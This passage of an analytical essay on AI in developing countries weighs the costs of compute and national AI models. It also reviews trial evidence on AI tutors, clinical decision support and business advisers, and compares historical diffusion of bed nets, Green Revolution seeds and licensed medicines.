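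Governments can also use the records that improve public services for surveillance. A ministry that links tax, health and phone data can find families who qualify for help without making them fill in forms, but it can also find a protester's relatives. The World Bank recommends linking records across agencies and, in the same report, cites research showing that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technology, such as facial recognition, after political unrest. Much therefore depends on whether a country has independent regulators or courts that can refuse the government, because without them citizens have fewer protections against the same tools. Senegal's data protection commission blocked the use of facial recognition to monitor employees, and Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that AI can't replace human judgement in court decisions.

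Subscriptions raise a similar privacy problem on a smaller scale. Malta's scheme ties access to a national identity record, and Emerging Europe notes that the full terms on storing and using people's prompts were not public. An agency needs to know who has already claimed a free year, but not what they ask the AI. Students in Estonia valued an assurance that nobody would use their conversations to train the model.

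### Building models and computing capacity

The World Bank divides a country's options into three steps: adopting existing AI tools as they are; adapting them to local languages, laws and needs, as Sunbird AI did in Uganda; and advancing AI by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. It recommends that developing countries take the steps in that order, and thinks most can gain a great deal without reaching the last.

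The scale of spending supports this advice. The World Bank expects five American companies to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output. In March 2024, India approved about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years for its national AI programme, or less than 90 cents per Indian.

India put much of this money into shared computing capacity. By late 2025 the programme was offering start-ups and researchers about 38,000 AI chips at roughly ₹65 (75 cents) an hour. The discount matters little to somebody who only wants to adapt a model. Sunbird's largest training run, for example, would cost $48 instead of $320, a small saving next to its other expenses. The discount matters more for a service that has to run every day, because running one chip all month would cost about $540 instead of the $1,440 assumed for Sunbird's kind of server.

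The capacity is still small for a country of that size. If all 38,000 chips were used only to answer questions, at 50,000 answers a day each, every Indian would get about 1.3 answers a day, and no chips would remain for training or research. Subsidised compute of this kind helps people who build services, but it can't replace the commercial services that most people use.

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an AI model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives an estimate of the computing power used.

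6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

If a chip manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the job takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $22 million at $5 an hour. That is nearly 70,000 times the computing power of Sunbird's largest run. (The actual bill depends on what the supercomputer cost and how efficiently it ran, and salaries come on top.)

That money doesn't buy a country the best model. Apertus was well behind the leading closed models when it came out, and Chinese companies have since published far larger open ones. But Apertus offers some things that an adapted Qwen or Gemma can't. Its makers documented the training data and published the code, so a hospital or a court can examine what went into the model. They also chose how much text to include in each language from the start. A developer who adapts an existing model usually keeps its way of splitting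 text into tokens, and with it any extra cost for local languages. A country that has trained a model also has people who know how to do it, which would be useful if companies stopped publishing theirs. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025.

Singapore's experience suggests that these advantages don't always justify building a model from scratch. In 2023 it committed S$70 million (about $52 million) to a programme of language models for South-East Asia. The earliest SEA-LION models were built from scratch, but later versions adapted open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The World Bank finds that SEA-LION and Latam-GPT, a similar model developed jointly by several Latin American countries, can sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global models. SEA-LION is also in public use, for example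 in GoTo's voice assistant in Indonesia. The public money bought data, tests and expertise in languages that companies had neglected, all of which can be reused each time a better base model appears.

Public data centres carry a different risk, because idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones. In an invented example, a government spends $100 million on a centre with 2,500 chips that last five years, plus $10 million a year to run it, for a total of $150 million. An hour's use of one chip costs $1.52 if the chips are in use 90% of the time, but $4.57 if they are in use only 30% of the time. If a company rents out similar chips for $2 an hour, the public centre saves money only when its chips are in use more than 68% of the time. If the rental price then falls to $1, the centre can't match it even with every chip in constant use.

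Falling prices make obsolescence a practical worry for public data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects that the huge data centres planned by France and Australia will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. But old chips still work, and a hospital doesn't need the newest ones to transcribe notes. Obsolescence is therefore a much weaker objection to a smaller public centre with a steady supply of ordinary work than to one meant to compete at the frontier.

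### How much control does a country need?

Besides a good price, many governments want "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the chips, data centres, models and data on which the country relies. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues for this from the perspective of developing countries. It reports that five cloud companies control more than 80% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that governments under financial pressure accept their terms. These governments then pay for every use, which leaves less money for building skills at home.

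The brief American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 has strengthened this case. A country whose tax office or hospitals ran on the model would have had to replace it at once.

The World Bank accepts that dependence is risky but warns that full sovereignty can become a "development trap". A national data centre still needs foreign chips and software. If a foreign company runs it, courts in that company's home country may be able to demand data from it. A country that builds its own version of everything also loses the savings of a large shared market, so the next layer of technology costs it more. Small countries lose the most, while the leading companies keep selling to all of them.

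A state that has promised a data centre also finds it hard to back out when residents object, as they have in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. Residents often object to the resources data centres use. Data centres use 20% of Ireland's electricity, according to Brookings, another American think tank, and compete with farmers for water in Brazil.

The World Bank recommends having several suppliers for each layer and making sure that systems can work together, so that a government can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. It favours open models, strong rules on data, and computing centres shared by neighbouring countries. Contracts should let an agency take its data to another company. But systems from different countries may not work together or may fall under conflicting laws. Some bottlenecks also remain. For example, using two cloud companies doesn't protect a government against a shortage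 of Nvidia's chips if both companies use them.

Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, defines sovereignty as the ability to choose a supplier, leave it, and judge its work. He thinks most developing countries cannot own the hardware but can still control a model, because they can download one.

Keeping the option to leave a commercial AI supplier can be fairly cheap. For about $36,000 a year, the assumed cost of a server like Sunbird's with part of an engineer's time, a health ministry could run an open model on its own records, test it against the commercial system, and switch to it in an emergency. The open model would be worse than the commercial system, and the ministry would need staff who had practised the switch. But the open model would still work if a supplier raised its prices or a foreign government intervened, and it would cost a tiny fraction of what a national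 data centre does.

Some countries may still have good reason to build their own models. An army may reasonably refuse to rely on foreign servers. Large countries such as India can also spread the cost of a national model over hundreds of millions of people, and may want an industry that earns money abroad. DT Next's *Two speed AI*, an opinion article from India, supports industrial policy for AI in developing countries, but names tight public finances, limited freedom to set policy and a weak business environment as obstacles. The case for building is therefore weakest in small, poor countries, which are also the most exposed to a supplier's decisions.

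### Who can afford it

In November 2026 David Grigorian warned in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI policies, and that they often measure the full cost poorly. Some of the cost never appears as spending. India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Uncollected taxes are as real a loss to a government as a subsidy, but parliament may never vote on them. Grigorian sees adoption as the affordable opportunity, with governments improving the conditions for businesses to use AI.

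Government spending on AI also competes with other urgent needs. The economist Rebeca Grynspan says in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design* that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing their debt than on health or education. *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund should make AI infrastructure a core part of what they finance. Loans would help countries that can't raise the money at once, but they would also add to those countries' debt, and the equipment may lose most of its value before the countries have repaid the loans.

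The same scheme would take up a much larger share of a poor state's revenue than a rich one's. Suppose a government collects $100 a year in taxes per citizen. Giving everyone ChatGPT Plus would cost $240 per person a year, more than twice its revenue. If only 5.6% of people took up the offer, as in Malta, it would still cost 13% of revenue. With the same take-up, ChatGPT Go at its Indian price of about $55 a year would cost 3%. Even then, everyone's taxes would pay for a service used mostly by people who already had phones, internet connections and schooling.

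Government contracts show a similar imbalance. The World Bank used an AI model to sort more than 6 million public contracts and find those in which governments bought AI for back-office work.

| Countries | Number of countries | AI contracts | Contracts per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 40 | 11,156 | 279 |
| Upper-middle-income | 43 | 1,190 | 28 |
| Lower-middle-income | 48 | 1,302 | 27 |
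| Low-income | 19 | 338 | 18 |

Rich countries, especially those in the European Union, publish their contracts more fully, so the real gap is probably smaller than the table shows. The contracts also differ in size, and they don't capture the use of free tools. Even so, high-income countries account for 80% of the total but have only a small minority of the world's people.

Poor governments can still help their citizens benefit from AI at little expense by cutting taxes on cheap phones, releasing public records in local languages for developers to use, and choosing services that work by voice call on a basic handset. The more expensive needs, such as electricity and internet access, predate AI. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection. If a ministry bought chatbot subscriptions for those schools, many pupils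 couldn't use them.

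## Does access to AI improve learning, health and incomes?

A pupil with electricity, an internet connection and a free chatbot may still learn nothing from using it. Usage figures can't show whether AI improves learning, health or incomes, because the people who tend to use it first are richer and better educated and would probably have done better anyway. The figures also don't distinguish between a pupil who asks for an explanation and one who copies the answer.

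A randomised trial assigns access to AI at random. If the two groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything else, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see. Most trials measure the effect of offering AI, counting people who are offered it but don't use it. In the identity for a country's gain, this effect is the share of people who use the system multiplied by the average gain per user. That is roughly what a ministry needs to know before buying a system.

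### Learning

Rori, an AI maths tutor in Ghana, works through text messages on basic phones and costs as little as $5 per student. In a trial published in 2024, it raised maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations, according to the World Bank. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a pupil from the middle of the group to above 64% of it.

World Bank researchers designed an after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria. According to Vota (2025), in mid-2024 teachers led 800 first-year senior secondary students through English exercises with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues compared students in the programme with others left out at random. After six weeks, those in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English, the main subject, was 0.23 standard deviations.

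*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a conference summary of the study, equates the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The World Bank assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries need at least 4.7 years of school to improve by one standard deviation. At that rate, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations equals about 1.5 years of school, and the gain in English alone equals about 1.1 years. Six weeks of classes can match a year of school only because many pupils learn so little in an ordinary year.

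The Nigerian students also did better in their school exams. The Decoder reports that these took place months after the programme ended and covered other subjects too, and that students who attended more sessions gained more. The link to attendance is weaker evidence than the trial itself, since keener students probably came more often. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor cited in the article, thinks the teachers' involvement was probably crucial. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the teachers and the extra hours of English.

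Other trials in middle-income countries had weaker results, as the World Bank's comparison shows.

| Trial | Test | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, maths tutor | Maths | +0.36 |
| Nigeria, chatbot with teachers | English, digital skills and AI | +0.31 |
| Nigeria, chatbot with teachers | Third-term school exams | +0.21 |
| China, reading chatbot | Learning words | +0.19 |
| China, reading chatbot | Understanding a story | −0.06 |
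| Türkiye, chatbot with safeguards | Maths exam without AI | −0.05 |
| Türkiye, ordinary chatbot | Maths exam without AI | −0.09 |

The World Bank puts the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations for about 30 sessions. But ten of the 17 estimates in this average come from the United States, and six of those ten come from a single programme that alternates human tutors with a computer platform. So the average is a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect learning in a Malawian school.

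In the Turkish study, students did better while they had either version of the chatbot. Once they lost access, those who had used the ordinary version did worse than students who had never had a chatbot. The safer version gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. The World Bank says this reduced the harm, though the two effects it compares are close.

An American experiment helps explain the difference. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a random half use AI. On tests taken without AI, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Students who had asked ChatGPT to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them handed in better essays but had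 no advantage a week later. This comparison is weak evidence, because students chose how to use the tool and only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it to do the work.

AI can also help pupils through their teachers. In Brazil, economists randomly chose which of 178 public schools would get Letrus, a tool that gives feedback on essays (Vota, *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, 2026). The World Bank reports that automated marking left teachers more time to discuss argument and structure with their students, who then did better in a college entrance exam. In a British trial, human tutors checked and corrected every message an AI tutor drafted. Google and Eedi's LearnLM team found that 66.2% of students taught this way then solved new kinds of problem, compared with 60.7% of those who had human tutors alone (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively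 support students*, 2025). The trial had only 165 students, and a school without enough tutors could not supervise the AI this way.

### Advice for health workers

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. At Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, they can use a tool called AI Consult. Its first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The later version reads the notes as the clinician types them and gives feedback automatically.

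The first large study of the later version covered 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). Reviewers judged the errors from written records, so the study could not show whether patients recovered faster.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patients' outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and checked for treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

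The AI group looks slightly worse in these figures, but the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while another had 90 with AI and 585 without. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so the trial did not establish any benefit to patients.

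The tool may still be worth using, because running the model costs 4 cents per patient. If it did prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, each one would cost $8 to prevent. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, a saving larger than the cost of running the model. These figures leave out software, support and training. Showing a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic can reasonably adopt such a cheap tool without waiting for that proof, as long as it watches for harm.

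Some of the benefit may come from a few serious cases. Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A trial of this size could easily miss the value of a few such cases, but a single story can't show how often they happen or how often the tool misleads someone.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice more directly. The study enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each patient saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, read the AI's feedback and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient, and later judged both versions of the plan, usually without knowing which was which.

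The health workers said the tool improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in more than half. But the doctors saw little improvement. They found a medicine missing from 38% of the original plans and about 36% of the revised ones, and the revised plans contained no fewer wrong diagnoses.

The AI also led the workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, even though the researchers had written its instructions to discourage excessive testing. One extra test of each kind was positive. Overall, tests that doctors thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. But these tests are cheap. The extra urine tests cost 50 cents each, so it took $7.50 to find one infection, which may well be worth it.

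The AI was more helpful with malaria, which is rare in Kano in the dry season. Workers dropped 31 malaria tests after reading its feedback, and 30 of those would have been negative. In the remaining case, the AI's feedback was to make sure the test was positive before giving the drug, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked whether the workers could tell good advice from bad. They used another AI model to sort each piece of advice by whether following it would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's.

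| Effect of following the advice | Pieces of advice per patient | Share that workers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the doctor's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from it | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

The workers followed helpful and unhelpful advice at almost the same rate, so having a human make the final decision did little to improve that decision. Clinicians at Penda, by contrast, often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice only 20% of the time. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

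A better model would therefore help more in Kano than at Penda. Workers in Kano adopt about a third of the advice they read, whatever its quality, so better advice would improve their plans. The advice at Penda is already good, and clinicians who set it aside need training, a supervisor, or fewer and clearer warnings.

The Kano study also casts some doubt on research that judges care from written notes. Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 patients strongly preferred the plans revised with AI, but the doctors who had met the patients saw no clear improvement. The academics may have been right, since many of the cases involved high blood pressure and they may have known more about its long-term risks. Or the AI may have made the notes more thorough without making the care much better. The same doubt applies to Penda's finding of fewer errors.

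### Reading eyes and lungs

AI has a stronger record at reading medical images. The job is narrow, the result is easier to check, and in many places nobody is available to do it. Low-income countries have only 910 radiologists between them, according to the World Bank.

Diabetes can damage the back of the eye and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage in time. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening saw 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got their result from an AI were 30.1% more likely to go to the specialist than those who waited for a person to grade the image of their eye. These figures measure gains in screening and referral, not how many patients kept their sight.

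Suppose an AI tool lets an eye clinic screen 140 people a day instead of 100, and 10% of them need a specialist. The clinic now refers 14 people a day instead of 10. If the local hospital can treat only 10, the waiting list grows by four a day and no more people are treated than before. If the hospital has room for the extra patients, the tool could save many people's sight.

The value of AI also depends on what it replaces. In Maharashtra, an assessment by the Indian government found that software was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis. In Nigeria, adding portable X-ray machines with AI to symptom checks at health camps found only eight more cases, at a much higher cost. Maharashtra already had X-ray machines, while the Nigerian camps had to pay for machines as well as software.

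### Incomes

In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, researchers describe a study they ran with 640 small business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. They gave half the owners an adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and the other half a standard business guide. Four-fifths of the owners had never used generative AI.

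On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, while those who were struggling did nearly 10% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they chose to follow. An owner advised to cut prices, for example, has to know whether the business could survive on a smaller margin.

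If a weak business makes $100 a month and a strong one makes $300, the measured effects would change their incomes to $90 and $345. Their combined income would rise by $35, but the gap between them would grow from $200 to $255.

This is the best trial of AI and incomes in a poor country, but it used GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. Today's models are far more capable and could ask about a shop's accounts before giving advice. But struggling owners had trouble choosing among the suggestions, and a better model will solve that only if it gives fewer bad ones or helps owners choose. The difference in results between strong and weak businesses is also less certain than the overall result, because it comes from comparing subgroups of the sample.

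Weather forecasts are easier to use. According to the World Bank, giving monsoon forecasts to farmers in the Indian state of Telangana brought benefits more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes. A farmer who knows that the rains will come late can delay planting or spend less on seed. This finding is about the value of forecasts, whether or not AI produces them. AI makes them cheaper, because a trained forecasting model may need only a laptop to run, while conventional methods need costly equipment and far more data. One forecast can also serve a whole district, and farmers can hear it on the radio.

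### Fitting the tool to the place

Some tools have failed because nobody had adapted them to local conditions. In Thailand, Google's eye-screening tool rejected more than 20% of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training data. The nurses went back to reading patients' histories and sent home those who seemed at low risk. In Vietnam, a British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse than it had in Britain, because the patients differed in age and in the diseases they had.

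Language, or even dialect, can cause similar failures. The World Bank reports that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria. When researchers replaced a single key word in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%. Newer models may do better, but a ministry would need to test them on the way its citizens speak.

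Some fixes are simple. Thai clinics could improve their lighting. A developer can connect a model to a database of local treatment rules, or give it data on how common malaria is in the district that month. Penda's tool had instructions to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines, and Rori used text messages, which suited the phones families already had.

Better information doesn't solve everything. In Kano, when Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan away from the doctor's.

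The evidence for adaptation is mostly failures like these and test scores such as Sunflower's in Uganda. None of the trials above gave one group a locally adapted system and another the original, so they can't show how much adaptation adds to people's health or income. The Turkish trial comes closest because it compared two versions of a chatbot, but they differed in how they taught rather than in local adaptation.

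### Can programmes repeat these results on a larger scale?

A search found 9,762 studies of AI health tools, but only 57 tested support for frontline workers, with real patients, in places with few resources. Of these, 17 measured effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. The World Bank therefore says that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure such effects, though its count would exclude good trials in rich countries' hospitals. Even so, 17 studies is very little for health ministries that must choose among hundreds of products.

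Research on AI in schools is growing quickly. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 studies that gave strong evidence of cause and effect, some of them 20-minute experiments. Stanford SCALE counted 52 in its November update of the review (2026). The earlier review found that students clearly did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it.

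Most of the trials were short. Penda's researchers followed patients for two weeks, which is too brief to show whether better diabetes treatment prevents a stroke years later, or whether clinicians gradually lose skills they no longer practise.

Results from small pilots may not last when a government expands them. The World Bank warns that published pilots may overstate the average effect. In a pilot, researchers choose willing schools and fix problems as they arise, while a national programme has to cope with reluctant teachers and broken phones. Pilots may also understate the benefit. Penda already had regular audits and digital records, so AI may have had less to improve there than in a badly run clinic, though such a clinic is also less likely to keep the notes the AI needs.

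### Who gains most within a country?

The results for Kenyan entrepreneurs suggest that AI favours people who are already doing well. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers that fits this pattern, in which only the senior lawyers kept some of their gains after the AI was taken away. But they also cite an experiment by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with less education kept some of theirs. Fesler and colleagues report that AI support for human tutors can be most effective for the less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

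The kind of help AI gives may explain part of this pattern. A tutor who gets a specific suggestion for the next step in a lesson has few options to weigh, and beginners have the most to learn from it. A shop owner who gets a long list of ideas needs experience to pick the right one. If so, programmes for people with less schooling should give narrow advice that is easy to check, or have somebody go through the advice with them. This is still a guess, because few trials have compared how the same tool affects weaker and stronger users.

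The trials also left out many of the poorest people. The students were in school, the entrepreneurs used WhatsApp, and Penda's patients attended private clinics in and around a capital city.

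## What do earlier technologies show about spreading benefits?

The trials of AI in schools, clinics and small businesses lasted weeks or months, while older technologies have had decades to spread. Some spread in the ways that people now propose for AI, through markets, free supply, open designs and joint action by many countries. How well they spread depended a good deal on who had paid for the invention, who could make copies, and whether anybody paid to adapt it to local conditions.

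### Technologies left to spread by themselves

In 1820, the average income in Western countries (here including Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) examines how much the spread of technology had to do with this. It follows 25 inventions of the past two centuries, including railways, telephones, tractors and computers, in 139 countries.

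For each invention, they fitted curves of the same shape to its use in every country. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later. A lower curve means the country used it less once it had arrived, for example by having fewer computers than expected for an economy of its size. Use grows fast at first and then slows, so the bend in the curve gives a rough arrival date even where the earliest records are missing.

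On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention, and non-Western countries then used it 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over time, new technologies arrived sooner everywhere, and the wait shortened most in poor countries. But the gap in intensity of use was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. In Comin and Mestieri's model of economic growth, these two trends increased the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9-fold from 1820 to 2000, about three-quarters of the actual 3.9-fold increase. Late arrival accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use for the divergence in the twentieth.

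The study leaves open why poorer countries used technologies less. Its measure of intensity combines the effects of everything from taxes to bad roads and a lack of credit, so a government can't use it to decide which obstacle to remove first.

The pattern may be changing. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the average wait had fallen from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. On average, developing economies still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies, but the gap had begun to narrow for the newest technologies. A chapter with the same title from WIPO, the UN's patent agency, gives 3G and 4G phone networks and wind power as examples. WIPO cautions that these technologies may be cheaper and easier to expand than earlier ones. Electric cars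 have spread more slowly because they need charging points and a strong grid.

Generative AI is too new for these long-run estimates, but it has reached almost everywhere with little delay. According to WIPO, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later. The remaining gap is in how much people use AI. Microsoft estimates that the rate of AI use in the Global South is 56% of the rate in the North. That is close to the historical average for intensity of use, but the match may be a coincidence, because Microsoft counts the people who use AI, while the historical measure covers the amount of use and adjusts for national income.

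Even when poorer countries catch up, it can take a long time. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year. At that rate, the gap takes about 17 years to halve.

### Free bed nets in Kenya

Charging a small fee is a common compromise between selling a product at full price and giving it away. In the 2000s, aid organisations disagreed about whether to charge for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Supporters argued that a fee would keep nets from going to people who wouldn't use them, and that people take better care of things they have paid for.

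Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested these arguments at 20 clinics for pregnant women in western Kenya. They assigned the clinics at random. Five gave nets away, five sold them for 15 cents each, three charged 30 cents and three charged 60 cents. The other four offered no nets, for comparison. A net cost about $6, so even the highest price covered only a tenth of that.

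Where nets were free, 99% of the women took one. That share fell to 92% at 15 cents, 82% at 30 cents and 41% at 60 cents. Some weeks later, interviewers made unannounced visits to the homes of 226 women who had a net. About 62% said they were using it, and in nearly all of those homes the net was hanging up. Women who had paid for their nets were not clearly more likely to use them than women who got them free.

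Because so few women bought the expensive nets, the study could not measure precisely how price affected use. But this hardly affects the main result. Among all the women who came to the clinics, 65% were using a net where nets were free, compared with 15% where they cost 60 cents. Even if every woman who paid 60 cents had used her net, the share there would have been only 41%.

Cohen and Dupas also tested whether the act of paying made women more likely to use a net. After some women had offered their money, the clinic surprised them with a lottery in which they could win a discount or a free net. All of them had been willing to pay the full price, so any difference in use would have come from the payment itself. The study found no significant difference, although the sample was again small. The fee also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Buyers were no more likely than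 women at the comparison clinics to be anaemic, a common sign of repeated malaria. Those who paid 60 cents were more likely to be literate, which suggests that the fee selected partly for wealth.

A net also protects the neighbours, because it kills mosquitoes and leaves fewer infected people for the surviving mosquitoes to bite. Cohen and Dupas estimated how many children's lives the nets would save under nine sets of assumptions about how strong these effects are. In these estimates, free nets saved two to four times as many lives per 1,000 pregnant women as nets at 60 cents. The cost per life was similar, at $200 to $662 for free nets and $175 to $678 for nets at 60 cents, so charging saved money mainly by protecting fewer people.

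J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, reports in its summary *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* that this study and similar ones helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees for preventive health products. But conditions in Kenya were favourable. Private manufacturers already made the nets, donors paid for them, clinics could hand them out, and years of advertising had taught people what nets were for. Cohen and Dupas warn that their results may not apply to unfamiliar products.

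### Seeds that anyone could copy

The new crop varieties of the Green Revolution are the closest parallel to open-weight models. In 1960, donors set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, and a sister centre for maize and wheat followed in Mexico. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations and several governments' aid agencies paid for both centres, partly to prevent famine and partly because the United States feared that hungry farmers would turn to communism. The centres put their varieties in the public domain. Farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant the next crop, and many sold or gave it to their neighbours.

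By 1970, five years after the new wheat reached India, farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of it. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) measured what the new varieties were worth using differences in when breeders released them for each crop.

Gollin and colleagues first compared each crop's yield after the release of improved seed with the yields of other crops in the same country and year. This removes the effect of anything that helped all crops at once, such as good weather. A crop's yield was on average 9% higher ten years after the first release, and 75% higher after 40 years, as more farmers switched and breeders kept improving the seed. They then used what each country had grown before the Green Revolution to predict how much it would gain and when. Countries that depended on rice gained earlier than those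 that grew cassava. Finally, they checked whether countries with larger predicted gains had become richer.

The Green Revolution's new crop varieties raised yields of food crops in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. Income rose too, partly because farming needed fewer workers and many of them moved to more productive jobs. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17%, or $1,273, lower in 2010. In the least developed countries, it would have been $392 lower. The total loss up to 2010 would have been about $83 trillion. The group of international research centres that grew out of the Green Revolution's first two now spends nearly $1 billion a year, so the return would be enormous even if the estimated loss were much too high.

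These figures leave out environmental damage and effects on world prices. They also describe economies where much of the population worked in farming, so we shouldn't expect a ten-year delay in AI to reduce income by 17% too.

Africa gained later, partly because breeders had less good material to start from. Scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, but had done much less work on the crops that many Africans relied on. The first improved millet came out in 1982, sorghum in 1983, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990, and the gains for sorghum and millet were modest even then. National research institutes also had to breed varieties for local soils and pests. They still do this today, and still rely on material from the international centres.

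Even with free seed, farmers had to buy fertiliser. The new wheat and rice did best with plenty of it, because their short, stiff stems could hold heavy grain without falling over.

### Shared licences for medicines

Seeds reproduce themselves, but making a modern drug requires a factory and, while its patents last, the patent owner's permission. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the international health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, negotiates with drug companies for the right to license their patents to makers of generic drugs. Those makers may then sell cheap copies in an agreed list of poorer countries. The pool began with HIV and later added hepatitis C, tuberculosis and Covid-19.

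A patent pool greatly reduces the negotiation needed. Suppose a pill combines three drugs owned by three companies, and ten manufacturers want to make it. Without a pool, they would need 30 agreements, but a pool would need only three with the owners and ten with the manufacturers.

The best-known success is dolutegravir, an HIV drug that ViiV Healthcare licensed to the pool in 2014, a year after American regulators approved it. By 2017, generic manufacturers had agreed to sell a daily pill combining it with two other drugs for about $75 per patient per year, and the price later fell below $45. Brand-name HIV treatment in the United States costs many thousands of dollars a year. ViiV gave up little, because it kept its markets in rich countries and could never have charged American prices in Malawi. Large manufacturers, mostly in India, already knew how to make HIV drugs, and international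 donors bought the drugs in bulk. Unitaid also helped pay for a version that dissolves in water for small children, who are too few and too poor to attract much private research.

Permission to make a drug doesn't guarantee that anyone will sell it. In *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, the economists Galasso and Schankerman found that licensing jumped when a patent entered the pool, but sales rose much less. Patent holders also decide which countries a licence covers. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, covered 95 countries with about 53% of the world's people, but left out Brazil. Middle-income countries are often left out because they are rich enough to be worth keeping as customers, even though they struggle to pay the full price.

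### Why COVAX came second

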